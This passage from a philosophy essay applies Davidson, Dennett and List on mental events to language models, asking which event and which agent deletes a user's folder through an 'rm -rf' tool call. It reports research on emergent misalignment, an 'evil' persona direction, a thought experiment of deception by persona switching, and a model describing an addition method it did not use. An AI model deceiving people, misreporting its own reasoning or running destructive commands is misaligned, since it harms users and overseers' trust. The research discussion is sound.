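Dennett does think that interests can sometimes settle more than which question we ask. Suppose Brown and Jones have different theories of what Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well over the years, but now Brown's implies that she will kill herself and Jones's implies that she will not. If she does, Dennett denies that this shows Brown was right about her all along, because Jones may have been right just as often in other cases where they disagreed. There could be two equally real patterns in Ella's behaviour, and no further fact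 about which of them contains her real beliefs. An observer would have to choose between the theories on practical grounds, for instance by preferring a simple theory with more errors to a complicated one with fewer.

Davidson thought rival interpretations were more like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales that always give equivalent readings. But Brown and Jones would place different bets, so Dennett's comparison seems better if such cases exist. They may be rare, since Dennett himself in 1981 called the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations practically negligible for human beings. Even in Ella's case, an observer's interests might decide between two good theories, but whether a theory is good depends on its record of successes and failures, which is the same whoever consults it.

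### Laws that nobody can state

Davidson's argument for token identity assumes that no strict laws link mental events to physical ones, but supervenience seems to imply such laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 1986 work by Cynthia and Graham Macdonald offers a way out. Davidson denied that there are strict laws on the basis of which anyone *can* predict or explain mental events. If "can" refers to what people are currently able to do, his claim is compatible with strict laws that nobody is currently able to state.

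This removes the contradiction, but it turns Davidson's thesis into a claim about human limitations. The encyclopedia compares it with the idea that people may regard themselves as free as long as they don't know what they will choose, even if the past has already determined it. But my choices can be determined, and governed by laws, without my knowing it. On the Macdonalds' reading, token identity also becomes a claim about what we may justifiably believe while we lack the laws, and we could lose that justification if neuroscience advanced far enough.

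Davidson needs the stronger claim that even a being with unlimited knowledge would find no strict law. Facts about our limitations can't support this. It has to follow from what beliefs and decisions are, which is why Davidson appealed to rationality. One defence of Davidson is that supervenience laws would have to include so much detail that the same conditions would probably never recur, making the laws useless for prediction. But a strict law about striking matches would have the same problem. Supervenience laws would also explain mental events even if nobody could use them to predict any.

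A defender of the stronger reading must also explain why the correlations that supervenience implies are not themselves strict laws. Davidson suggested that they hold only when other things are equal. The defender could instead use his view that supervenience applies only within the actual world. A law should let us infer what would happen in circumstances that never arise. A correlation that might have failed if the past had been different does not support such inferences, so it could have no exceptions and still not be a law. But it then begins to look like a coincidence, while materialists want to say that the physical facts *make* the woman's decision a decision.

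If these defences all failed and strict psychophysical laws existed, Davidson would lose a premise of his argument for token identity, but the mental level would not therefore be an illusion. A chess game implemented in the Game of Life would be just as real if an exact scheme specified which arrangements of cells count as which chess moves.

### Evidence for an identity

The reverse mistake is to reject an identity because nobody can verify it. Even if Leder is right that only correlations between types could be evidence for a particular identity, it does not follow that token identity requires type identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this inference confuses how we discover an identity with what makes it true. Jack the Ripper was one of the people in London in the autumn of 1888, even though the police never found out which one.

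We may also be able to get the evidence. Davidson allowed for rough correlations, with exceptions, between mental and physical kinds. Researchers could use these correlations to argue that a particular decision was a particular neural event.

Rejecting Davidson's argument from strict laws removes one reason to believe in token identity, but is not itself a reason to think token identity false.

### Tea or coffee

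When the woman is deciding between tea and coffee, it seems to her that she could take either. If physics is deterministic, her exact physical state and surroundings allow only one. Her alternatives may then exist only because she does not know what state she is in. List (2012) argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that her alternatives are real, because what is possible for an agent is different from what is physically possible.

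His argument depends on a definition of levels. As Himmelreich explains it, a level consists of a language and a set of possible worlds. The language determines what can be said at that level, and each world contains just enough detail to settle which of the language's sentences are true. The language of psychology can describe the woman as deliberating, but it can't describe the positions of individual ions, so two worlds at the psychological level cannot differ only in where the ions are.

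A map, σ, connects two levels by assigning to each lower-level world the one higher-level world that it realises, so the higher level supervenes on the lower. Many lower-level worlds can realise the same higher-level world, which allows multiple realisation.

Consider a toy case in which a world is a history of just two moments. Physical states 1 and 2 both realise "deliberating". State 3 realises "takes tea" and state 4 realises "takes coffee". The laws of physics take 1 to 3 and 2 to 4, so there are two physical histories, and the map gives

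$$\sigma(1,3) = (\text{deliberating},\ \text{takes tea})$$

$$\sigma(2,4) = (\text{deliberating},\ \text{takes coffee})$$

A level is deterministic if no two of its histories match up to some moment and then diverge. The physical level is deterministic because its two histories differ from the start, but the agent's level is not, because both of its histories begin with "deliberating" and then diverge.

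If state 4 also realised "takes tea", the agent's level would be deterministic too. So multiple realisation makes it possible for the woman to have alternatives in List's sense, but does not guarantee that she has any. In *Free Will Is Real*, an interview with Horgan, List accepts that discovering strict determinism in psychology would count against free will.

The obvious objection is that the woman is always in either state 1 or state 2 while she deliberates, and if she is in state 1, she will take tea. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, argues that the world then allows only one option, and that we believe there are others because our knowledge is limited. On this view, if we added the physical facts to our psychological description, we would see that only one thing could happen. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" to argue that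 physical information bears on what is possible for an agent. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, offers a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out alternatives at the agent's level, a result that List had said would refute him.

The disagreement is about what we hold fixed when we ask what else the woman could have done. *No Easy Compatibilism* describes the usual ways of reconciling determinism with the ability to do otherwise, which deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws are. Many philosophers find both denials hard to accept. List seems to avoid both, but only because he holds less of the past fixed. In the toy case, the woman's past as an agent is the same whether she takes tea or coffee, but her physical past is different.

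List replies that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is deterministic without saying at which level. State 1 is not a state that psychology can describe, so the objection changes the level. He compares choices with the weather in another interview, Nautilus' *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019). There is no weather at the level of individual air molecules, which may well behave deterministically. At the level of the weather, today's conditions leave several possibilities open for later in the week, each with a probability. List says that meteorologists leave out the molecules because they are looking for large-scale regularities, not out of ignorance. He thinks that if we accept determinism because our best physics implies it, we should also accept chance where our best meteorology implies it.

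This comparison gives List less support than he needs. Forecasters use finer measurements when they can get them, and these can improve a forecast. If a Martian who knew the position of every molecule told us it would certainly rain on Thursday, we would be foolish to keep betting as if the chance were 30%. In the toy case, the chance of coffee might be one half given "deliberating", but it is zero given state 1.

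Still, List is right that the alternatives are not only a matter of ignorance. The Martian would agree that deliberating can lead to tea or to coffee, and his agreement would not depend on ignorance. But he would deny that a woman in state 1 might take coffee. If token identity is true, the woman's deliberating on Tuesday was a particular physical event. Suppose that event was her being in state 1. Then it was bound to lead to tea, and only a different event of the same mental kind could have led to coffee. List's alternatives would belong to the kind of event and not to the event that occurred. List would do better with Pereboom's view that neural events constitute mental ones, since the same deliberation might then have been realised by state 2. Even that would not satisfy someone who thinks that freedom requires more than one possible future from exactly the same physical past.

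Kokko also worries about control. Suppose the agent-level description of the woman includes all her reasons, and they favour tea, but coffee is still open. She might then take coffee against her own reasons, and no one should want that kind of freedom. If the description leaves out some of her reasons, coffee may be open only because the description is incomplete. List distinguishes having options from behaving randomly. He thinks a rational agent systematically chooses what her goals and beliefs support, while the other options remain available until she chooses. Kokko thinks List's account does not secure this control, and suggests that an agent's reasons should be able to determine her choice, with the indeterminism elsewhere at the psychological level.

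### What holds whoever is asking

A higher level is more than a convenience if it supports *counterfactuals* (claims about what would have happened if something had been different) that are true regardless of what anyone knows or cares about. In one of List's examples, he asks a taxi driver to take him to Paddington Station, and the next day to St Pancras. If he had asked for St Pancras on the first day, the driver would have taken him there. That is true whether or not any observer has thought about it or is interested in taxis.

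Dennett's example is a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. It will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by will understand it. Changing the colour or typeface would make less difference than changing what the sign means to the people who read it. Dennett takes this to show that meaning has causal power, which we can test in the usual way, by varying one thing and seeing what else changes. Which of these tests we carry out may depend on our interests, but the results do not.

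The lectern fails such a test. We can say that it wants to stay where it is, but we could not make it move by changing what it supposedly wants. We also have no reason to think that a child born an hour later, under a different star sign, would have had a different character because of the sign.

A thermostat passes, at least in a small way, since turning up the dial would have kept the boiler on for longer. So there is a real pattern in what it does, but this doesn't show that it has beliefs about the temperature. As Dennett points out, someone could connect the same device to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed instead. If the device had eyes and ears, knew some geography and could buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to find another job it could do without being changed inside, and easier to say that its states were about the room.

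## What the event is, and who the agent is, when a neural network produces an output

Davidson imagined something that behaved exactly like a person and asked how much a complete account of its wiring would reveal about it. The question doesn't arise in the same way for a thermostat, because its wiring is well understood and nobody expects it to reveal a hidden mind.

### An artificial man

In *The Material Mind* (1973), Davidson imagined that scientists understand the physics of the human brain perfectly and use that knowledge to build an artificial man called Art. Art is made of the same materials as a man, down to the rods and cones in his eyes, and he moves and makes sounds just as a man would. His builders can explain every movement in physical terms. Davidson thought they would learn much less from this about Art's beliefs, desires and intentions than one might expect.

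If someone sticks a pin into Art, he jumps away and makes a sound like "Ouch!" His builders can explain how the pin caused the movement, and they can also describe the movement as a reaction of pain and surprise. Davidson agreed that they could match physical and psychological descriptions in this way for any finite list of events. To translate physics into psychology, they would also have to cover cases that are not on the list. "Believes that Beethoven died in Vienna" applies to indefinitely many such possible cases, and the builders have no reason to expect those cases to share a physical property with the ones they have seen.

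Davidson compared this with truth. A consistent and rich enough language can describe each of its true sentences individually, but it cannot contain a predicate that applies to all of them and to nothing else. The comparison shows that having a description for each case does not guarantee a description for the whole class, but it doesn't show that beliefs are like true sentences in this respect. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, points out that the result about truth rests on Alfred Tarski's exact theory, and that Davidson had no comparable theory of the mind.

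Davidson's better argument is about interpretation. Suppose the builders discover exactly which sights make Art say "That's a whale". To know whether he means *whale*, they must also know what he would say if he learned that the animal was not a mammal. His answer would depend on what he means by "mammal", which depends on what he would say about other things, and so on. The builders can calculate these answers without waiting for Art to give them, but they still have to interpret them as they would a man's, by looking for a mostly consistent set of beliefs that makes sense of them.

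What is inside Art still matters. If the builders found a radio receiver in him and learned that someone was using it to make him move, they would stop thinking that he had a mind. But finding circuits of the sort engineers use to process information would not show that Art had any information, because the signals in them might be information for the builders but not for him.

Suppes accepted Davidson's conclusion that psychology does not reduce to physics, but he thought Davidson had exaggerated the contrast between them. Physicists also study open systems and rely on statistical laws. Psychologists have precise statistical laws too, such as a two-parameter model that gives the probability that a child learning a mathematical concept will answer correctly on each trial. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks psychology must be vague, but the model does not connect the child's learning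 to the physics of her brain, so it does not count against Davidson's claim about Art.

### Which event deletes the folder?

A language model resembles Art in one respect: anyone who has the weights, the input and the random numbers can write out every step of the arithmetic that leads to an answer. This arithmetic describes what happens physically in some computer chips, and nobody supposes that anything more is needed to produce the answer. Token identity is therefore easy to establish here. Davidson needed an argument about strict laws to show that a woman's greeting was a physical event, though everyone agreed that she had greeted someone. With a network, everyone agrees that the events are physical, and the dispute is over whether any of them is also an act.

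Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to free some space on his computer, and the model produces the text `rm -rf old_backups`. On Unix systems, this command deletes the folder `old_backups` and everything in it. The model cannot delete anything by producing text alone. A separate program reads the text, detects the command and passes it to the user's computer, which carries it out. Engineers call this arrangement a *tool call*. Let's say the command is six tokens long.

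The smallest event that could count as the act is one pass through the network. The pass before the first text token might give "rm" a probability of 0.6 and "ls" 0.3. The folder may still not be deleted, because the token chosen could be "ls", which begins a command that only lists files. This pass is therefore at most like being inclined to delete something.

Sampling then selects "rm", but it would work the same way if the text were about the weather. When a man rolls a die to choose between two restaurants, he is the one who chooses. Similarly, sampling may be part of an act, but it is unlikely to be the whole act.

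The production of the complete command is a better candidate. It consists of six passes and six draws, and each pass after the first takes account of the text tokens already drawn. Like a wedding, it is an event with parts spread over time. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026), a paper about which entities associated with language models might be minds, describes evidence that processing in a network can concern more than the next text token. Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude to continue a rhyme after a line ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active before the model had produced any of the next line, which ended in "rabbit".

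The deletion happens slightly later, on another machine, but it need not involve a second act, any more than Anscombe's case of the man at the pump does. Davidson would count producing the command, deleting the backups and destroying the only copies of the user's holiday photographs as one event. The second and third descriptions are true of that event because of what it caused. The same six text tokens would have deleted nothing if the user had wanted them as a textbook example and no program had been waiting to run them.

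It is harder to say what must come before the command for it to be an act. Davidson discussed Hume's admission, in an appendix to the *Treatise*, that he could not reconcile two of his own theses. Davidson took reasons to be causes, so if Hume's words were an admission, a desire to reveal the difficulty helped to cause them. To identify the admission with a physical event, we must therefore find that desire among the event's causes. Likewise, producing the command is a purposive act only if its causes include a reason for it, and we cannot tell from a list of passes and draws whether they do.

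### One command on many chips

Critics of token identity objected that human actions have no exact location in the nervous system. A model's command is spread even more widely. Beckmann and Butlin explain that several chips often process a single conversation, and its successive steps may run on servers in New York, Texas and California. One chip can also process many conversations at once, so a chip computing part of the command to delete the backups may also be computing part of a recipe for another user.

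This causes trouble for Davidson's 1985 criterion, by which events are identical if they occupy the same region of space and time. If the same chips produce the command and the recipe during the same second, and we take the chips as the region, then producing the command and producing the recipe are the same event. His 1969 criterion, which requires identical events to have the same causes and effects, gives a better answer, because only one of these events deleted a folder. Someone who prefers the 1985 criterion could choose smaller regions, containing only the parts of the chips handling the numbers for one conversation. But to find those parts, we must already know which numbers belong to which conversation.

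The command is still physical. A general election takes place in thousands of polling stations, and the same stations can host two elections on the same day. We count elections by how votes lead to results and pay little attention to the buildings. The philosopher Derek Shiller recommends a similar approach to digital minds, starting with the pattern of activity and using it to determine which pieces of hardware are involved.

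### The weights, the hardware or the conversation

Davidson told Art's interpreters to make sense of the whole pattern of his behaviour. They know which behaviour is his because it all comes from one body. With a language model, we have to decide which outputs belong together before asking whether they make sense as the behaviour of one agent.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He thinks these are virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he denies that the agent is the model, the function defined by the weights, partly because a model is abstract and does not change during a conversation. The same model also behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires would fit it. He denies that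 the agent is the hardware because one conversation can move between machines.

That leaves the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. An online forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, reports Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart. Many machines around the world implement the cart, but a customer can still put things in it and find them there later. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that a scattered thing cannot be real, but it does not show that the virtual instance is an agent.

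When an operator switches a conversation from one model to another, such as one better at reasoning, Chalmers prefers to say that the agent is the *thread*, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this account concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology (what experience is like). We need the mechanics to find out who deleted a folder, though the complaint may be fair when applied to an account of minds in general.

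The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that not even a virtual instance lasts through a conversation. In his view, successive passes share only the written transcript and similar weights, which is too little to make them stages of one individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he has overlooked *attention*, the mechanism by which a network uses earlier parts of a text. For each text token, at each layer, the network computes "keys", which work like index entries, and "values", which hold information, and stores both in a cache. At a later text token, it computes a "query", compares it with the stored keys and adds in the values whose keys match best.

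The amount of information involved is large. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, Beckmann and Butlin count the links that reach back from the 101st text token as

$$8 \text{ heads} \times 80 \text{ layers} \times 100 \text{ earlier positions} = 64{,}000$$

and each link carries 128 numbers. In the rhyme, these links carry the "rabbit" feature forward while the line is still unfinished.

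A different model cannot use the stored keys and values, so it has to process the transcript from the beginning and might settle on "habit" as its rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that when the model changes, one mind replaces another, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. Suppose the switch comes after "rm -rf old_" and the second model adds "backups" where the first would have added "logs". On the thread view, a single agent wrote the whole command and deleted the backups, whereas on the virtual instance view, two agents each wrote part of the command.

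Birch can reply that the cache contains almost nothing that the weights and the transcript do not already determine. When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, operators usually rebuild the cache from the transcript, and Beckmann and Butlin say that the result is almost identical. Beckmann and Butlin are right that a great deal of structured information affects each new text token, and that a reader of the transcript would not see it. Whether this information makes the passes stages of one individual depends on whether it must persist, or whether it is enough that the system can reconstruct it.

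### The character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a chatbot's replies are a kind of role play. A language model learns from many kinds of human writing, so it can continue a text in the voice of a physician, a conspiracy theorist or a Shakespearean villain. On this account, the model is a simulator and not an agent, and its characters seem too numerous and short-lived to be agents either. If so, asking who deleted the backups is like asking who killed Polonius at a performance of *Hamlet*. Hamlet did, in the play, but nobody in the theatre killed anyone. The comparison fails in an important respect, because the user's folder really is gone.

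*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an account from the AI company Anthropic, also describes the chatbot as a character but gives one character special status. To predict the next line of a story about two rivals for a job, a model needs some representation of what each of them wants, so it learns to simulate many characters during its initial training. Later training refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant", which users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do with characters in a novel.

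Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and the model began to express hostility to humans in answers unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious character more likely. If the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is merely obedient, and the general hostility does not appear. This explanation is attractive because it accounts for both results even though the code is essentially the same.

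### Personas inside the network

Beckmann and Butlin argue that some characters also correspond to something identifiable in the activations. They call a character a *persona* if it is a stable, recurring set of dispositions that we can interpret as broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Their case consists of three hypotheses, and the evidence for them is uneven in quality.

The first is that certain directions in the activations, called *persona vectors*, affect behaviour in almost every context. Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan changed a model so that it answered a coding question with `rm -rf`. When they asked it which guest it would invite to dinner, it answered "Hitler". Other researchers have found a direction for "evil". Adding it to the activations produces malicious answers, and subtracting it suppresses them. These interventions work in the middle layers and hardly at all in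 the late ones, so the direction seems to influence how the network arrives at an answer, not just the final wording.

Even the network's evaluations can depend on the persona. Oscar Gilg and colleagues found a direction that is strongly active when the Assistant has a task it prefers, such as creative writing, and weakly active when the task is to write a phishing email. Under the evil persona, the same direction is strongly active for the phishing email. The direction therefore seems to track the current character's preferences.

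The second hypothesis is that a few directions account for most of the differences between characters. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions in 275 roles, including "analyst", "ghost" and "bohemian", and averaged the activations for each role. It took 4 directions to account for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles similar to the Assistant, such as librarian and teacher, to roles such as demon and nomad.

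The third hypothesis is that personas occupy separate regions, which a model tends to enter and stay in. Beckmann and Butlin suggest an Assistant region, an evil region and a region for "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious being that some users believe they have discovered in a chatbot. Lu and colleagues found that a model drifted away from the Assistant as a conversation turned to its supposed inner life. When they kept the activations near the Assistant's end of the main direction, Aura did not appear.

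These results support the first hypothesis well but the third much less, because characters could vary along a small number of directions and still shade smoothly into one another. To show that the regions are separate, researchers would have to find that models rarely remain between them. Some indirect evidence for this is that models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on dangerous sports advice shift in very similar directions.

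Beckmann and Butlin also did two small experiments on one model, Qwen 3 32B, and call the results preliminary. In the first, they held the activations near the Assistant while the model produced its replies, but not while it processed the user's messages. The activations during the user's messages barely changed, which suggests that the model's persona is not active while it processes them. In the second, they altered the cache of a conversation in which Aura had appeared, moving the stored information from the model's own replies towards the Assistant. Asked "who are you?" ten times with each cache, the model always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine" with the original and a "language model" with the altered one. So the character seems to last partly because the network draws on traces of it from earlier replies.

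### Three candidates for the agent

Beckmann and Butlin end with three candidates for a mind, each of which could also be the agent that deleted the folder. The first is the virtual instance. On their *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which a single persona is active, so if the active persona changes from the Assistant to Aura, a second mind replaces the first. On their *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona's behaviour, and Aura is the same individual in every conversation where it appears.

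| View | Same agent after a change of character? | Same agent after a change of model? | Same agent in another conversation with the same model and character? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virtual instance | Yes | No | No |
| Instance-persona | No | No | No |
| Model-persona | No | No | Yes |

One argument for the virtual instance is that people can survive great changes of character. After an iron rod went through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker, in 1848, his friends said that he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think that one man lived through the accident. An advocate of the instance-persona view can reply that Gage kept the same body, and that a model has nothing comparable. But Gage also kept his memories, and a new persona similarly has access to everything in the cache from before it appeared. The instance-persona view therefore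 implies that an individual can come into existence already connected to somebody else's past. If personas are inactive during the user's messages, advocates of the view must also explain how the individual survives the gaps.

The model-persona view fits the reaction of a user who loses his account, gets the same model to produce Aura again and feels he has got her back. Its main difficulty is that the two Auras share no memories. If one user tells Aura that a minister has resigned and another tells her that he has not, a single mind may believe both. Beckmann and Butlin answer that such a mind would have independent branches, and that contradictory beliefs in different branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. This answer is weak because a person who changes her mind can usually remember what she used to think, while neither branch has access to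 the other.

The same physical event was the production of the command whichever of these views we choose, but the choice affects which other events we should consult to explain it. If the model had drifted into a malicious persona, that would help to explain why it produced a destructive command, while the rest of the conversation would explain why the command named this folder. The instance-persona view combines the persona and the conversation, so it seems the best of the three for explaining a single command. The model-persona view is more useful to an engineer who wants to know whether other users are in danger. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no one answer that is right for every purpose.

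### Acts that belong to no character

Some outputs do not come from any character. When a user's message consisted only of the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of a Python program. Marks and colleagues think the network continued the message as if it were a fragment of code. If that code had included a command to delete a folder, and a tool had run it, the folder would have been deleted without the Assistant doing anything.

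Marks and colleagues also ask whether the network might have goals of its own. People who suspect it does often picture it as a "shoggoth", an alien monster that wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. One experiment counts against the simplest version of the second view, on which the network only predicts text. A user promises Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, and the network has to complete the *user's* report of the result. In one case it gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Before its later training, the network usually gave the two about equal probabilities. So the preference affects text that is not in the Assistant's voice. But Marks and colleagues note that the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters,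 so the result is not good evidence for a shoggoth.

They also describe how a system could deceive people without any character lying. Imagine that a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to simulate Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob sincerely says that he doesn't know, and Alice isn't answering, so both persona views imply that neither mind has lied. On the virtual instance view, a single agent has the information and denies having it, but the switch may only be a reaction to the word "Olympics". In that case, the likeliest deceivers are the developers, who are responsible for the model's denial in roughly the way the person with the transmitter would be responsible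 for Art's movements.

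## How a high-level description is tied to a network's circuits

"The network planned the rhyme" and "the network switched to Bob" are claims about what happens between an input and an output. The output alone cannot confirm them, since networks that work differently can produce the same text. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* therefore study the weights and activations. They start in roughly the position of Malcolm's imaginary neurophysiologists. As Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, anyone can already work through a network's arithmetic from beginning to end. Researchers still lack a description that people can understand and that is also true of the arithmetic.

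### When an algorithm is true of a network

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a high-level description of a network is true. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version of it. The low-level model, $\mathcal{L}$, is the network, with its activations as variables. The high-level model, $\mathcal{H}$, is a simple algorithm with a few variables, such as "the sum of the first two numbers".

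A map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. It assigns a group of activations to each of the algorithm's variables, turns the activity of each group into a value, and ignores the activations left over. Another map, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *I* that ω translates,

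$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_I)=\mathcal{H}_{\omega(I)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_I$ is the state that the network reaches after *I*. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

List's map σ also connects two levels, but List did not require interventions at the two levels to agree. Requiring this agreement rules out descriptions that fit a network only when nobody intervenes on it.

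The map τ can assign the same value to many patterns of activity, so it allows multiple realisation within a single network. Geiger and colleagues connect this with Yablo's example of a pigeon whose pecking is easier to explain if scarlet and crimson count as a single value, red.

### Swapping in a sum

Suppose a network takes three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and always adds them correctly. Someone proposes that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

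$$S=X+Y,\qquad O=S+Z$$

She also claims that a certain group of neurons stores *S*. (A neuron is a unit whose activation is a single number.) Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test claims like this with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on 4, 5, 6 and record the activity of those neurons. Then they run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the neurons' activity with the recorded values. The corresponding change in the algorithm sets *S* to 9 and leaves *Z* at 3. If the description is right, the network will output 12 instead of 6.

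An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in 4, 5, 6 is three more than the matching number in 1, 2, 3, so neurons that stored *Y* + *Z* or *X* + *Z* would also produce 12. Stanford AI Lab's version of the example starts from 1, 3, 5, which separates these possibilities:

| What the neurons store | Output for 1, 2, 3 after the swap | Output for 1, 3, 5 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
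| *X* + *Y* | 12 | 14 |
| *Y* + *Z* | 12 | 12 |
| *X* + *Z* | 12 | 13 |
| *X* + *Y* + *Z* | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 9 |

The last row matters because a group of neurons can carry information that has no effect on the output. A researcher might be able to read the sum of the first two numbers from such neurons, but swapping their activity would not change the output.

One successful swap is not enough, so researchers try many and report the percentage in which the network and the algorithm agree, called *interchange intervention accuracy*. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that takes two true-or-false inputs and gives the right answer for all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables, and each is tested on all 16 ordered pairs of these combinations, for a total of 32 swaps. The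 network and the algorithm disagree on 6 of them, so the accuracy is 81.25%, which means that the way the network reaches its right answers doesn't fully match the algorithm.

Large networks seldom match a simple algorithm exactly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers who study them are in practice looking for approximate abstractions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of GPT-2 small, an early language model, adding three numbers between 1 and 10. At a given layer, the model might still hold the three numbers separately, might have added any two of them, or might have added all three. The right description may vary with the input.

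### Maps that fit any algorithm

So far the map τ has been simple, picking out some neurons and reading off a number. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be simple, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a requirement, almost any network fits almost any algorithm for the task it performs.

Their proof makes five assumptions:

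- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if different inputs always produce different activations, someone can build a map that makes a layer appear to store *X* + *Y* when it doesn't. The map uses the activations to identify the input and adds *X* and *Y* itself, and the result is treated as what the layer stores. When an intervention changes the sum, the map computes what the algorithm would now output and selects activations that lead to that output. The network therefore passes every test even though the map does the addition.

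Philosophers know this problem from Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1988 that an ordinary rock carries out every simple computer program if we can choose freely enough how to map the rock's physical states to the program's.

Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the other person's name accordingly. The models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones learned the task. With a powerful enough map, however, the algorithm fitted even untrained models with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although their weights were still random and they could not do the task at all.

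The usual restriction is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. This assumes that networks store information along directions in that space. In the largest model, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot justify the intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned some of the task too. Growing evidence also suggests that networks store some information in ways that a linear map would miss.

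Researchers could instead weigh a more complicated map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled way of deciding how much complexity to allow. Or they could require the map to work on inputs it was not fitted to. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with new names, its accuracy was low.

This last requirement seems the most promising because it resembles Dennett's test for real patterns. A map that has only memorised names will fail on new names, just as a gambler who has only memorised the dots so far will lose money on the next one. But passing the test would not show that only one algorithm fits, because other researchers have found that several algorithms can be abstractions of the same network.

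### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. A language model that answers "95" might do the same, or it might use another method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which method Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, uses.

The researchers first trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. The imitation has many more possible features, but only a few are active at once, so it is easier to say what each one responds to. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others and drew the result as a diagram. The diagram describes the imitation, which may differ from the original, so they tested the diagram by suppressing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the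 output changed as expected.

In the addition problem, the researchers found two paths working side by side. On one path, features for numbers of roughly the right size led to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these two sum features select 95. Interventions can distinguish this method from the school method. For example, if the diagram is right, putting in the features for "9 plus 9" should make the answer end in 8 without much effect on its rough size.

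When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing the sum. *How a LLM thinks*, a newsletter article on the research, lists the result under "lack of meta-cognition".

A person may be in a similar position. Someone who sees 7 + 8 and immediately answers 15 usually cannot say how her brain retrieved the number, but she can say that she just knew it, as Dennett's man at the stove just knew which part of him hurt. The model, however, produced a detailed account of a method it had not used. That method correctly adds 36 and 59, so nobody could have found the mistake in the account by checking the arithmetic.

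### Choosing the rhyme first

The same researchers ran the "rabbit" experiment, in which the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. A model that looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line would show no trace of the rhyme there.

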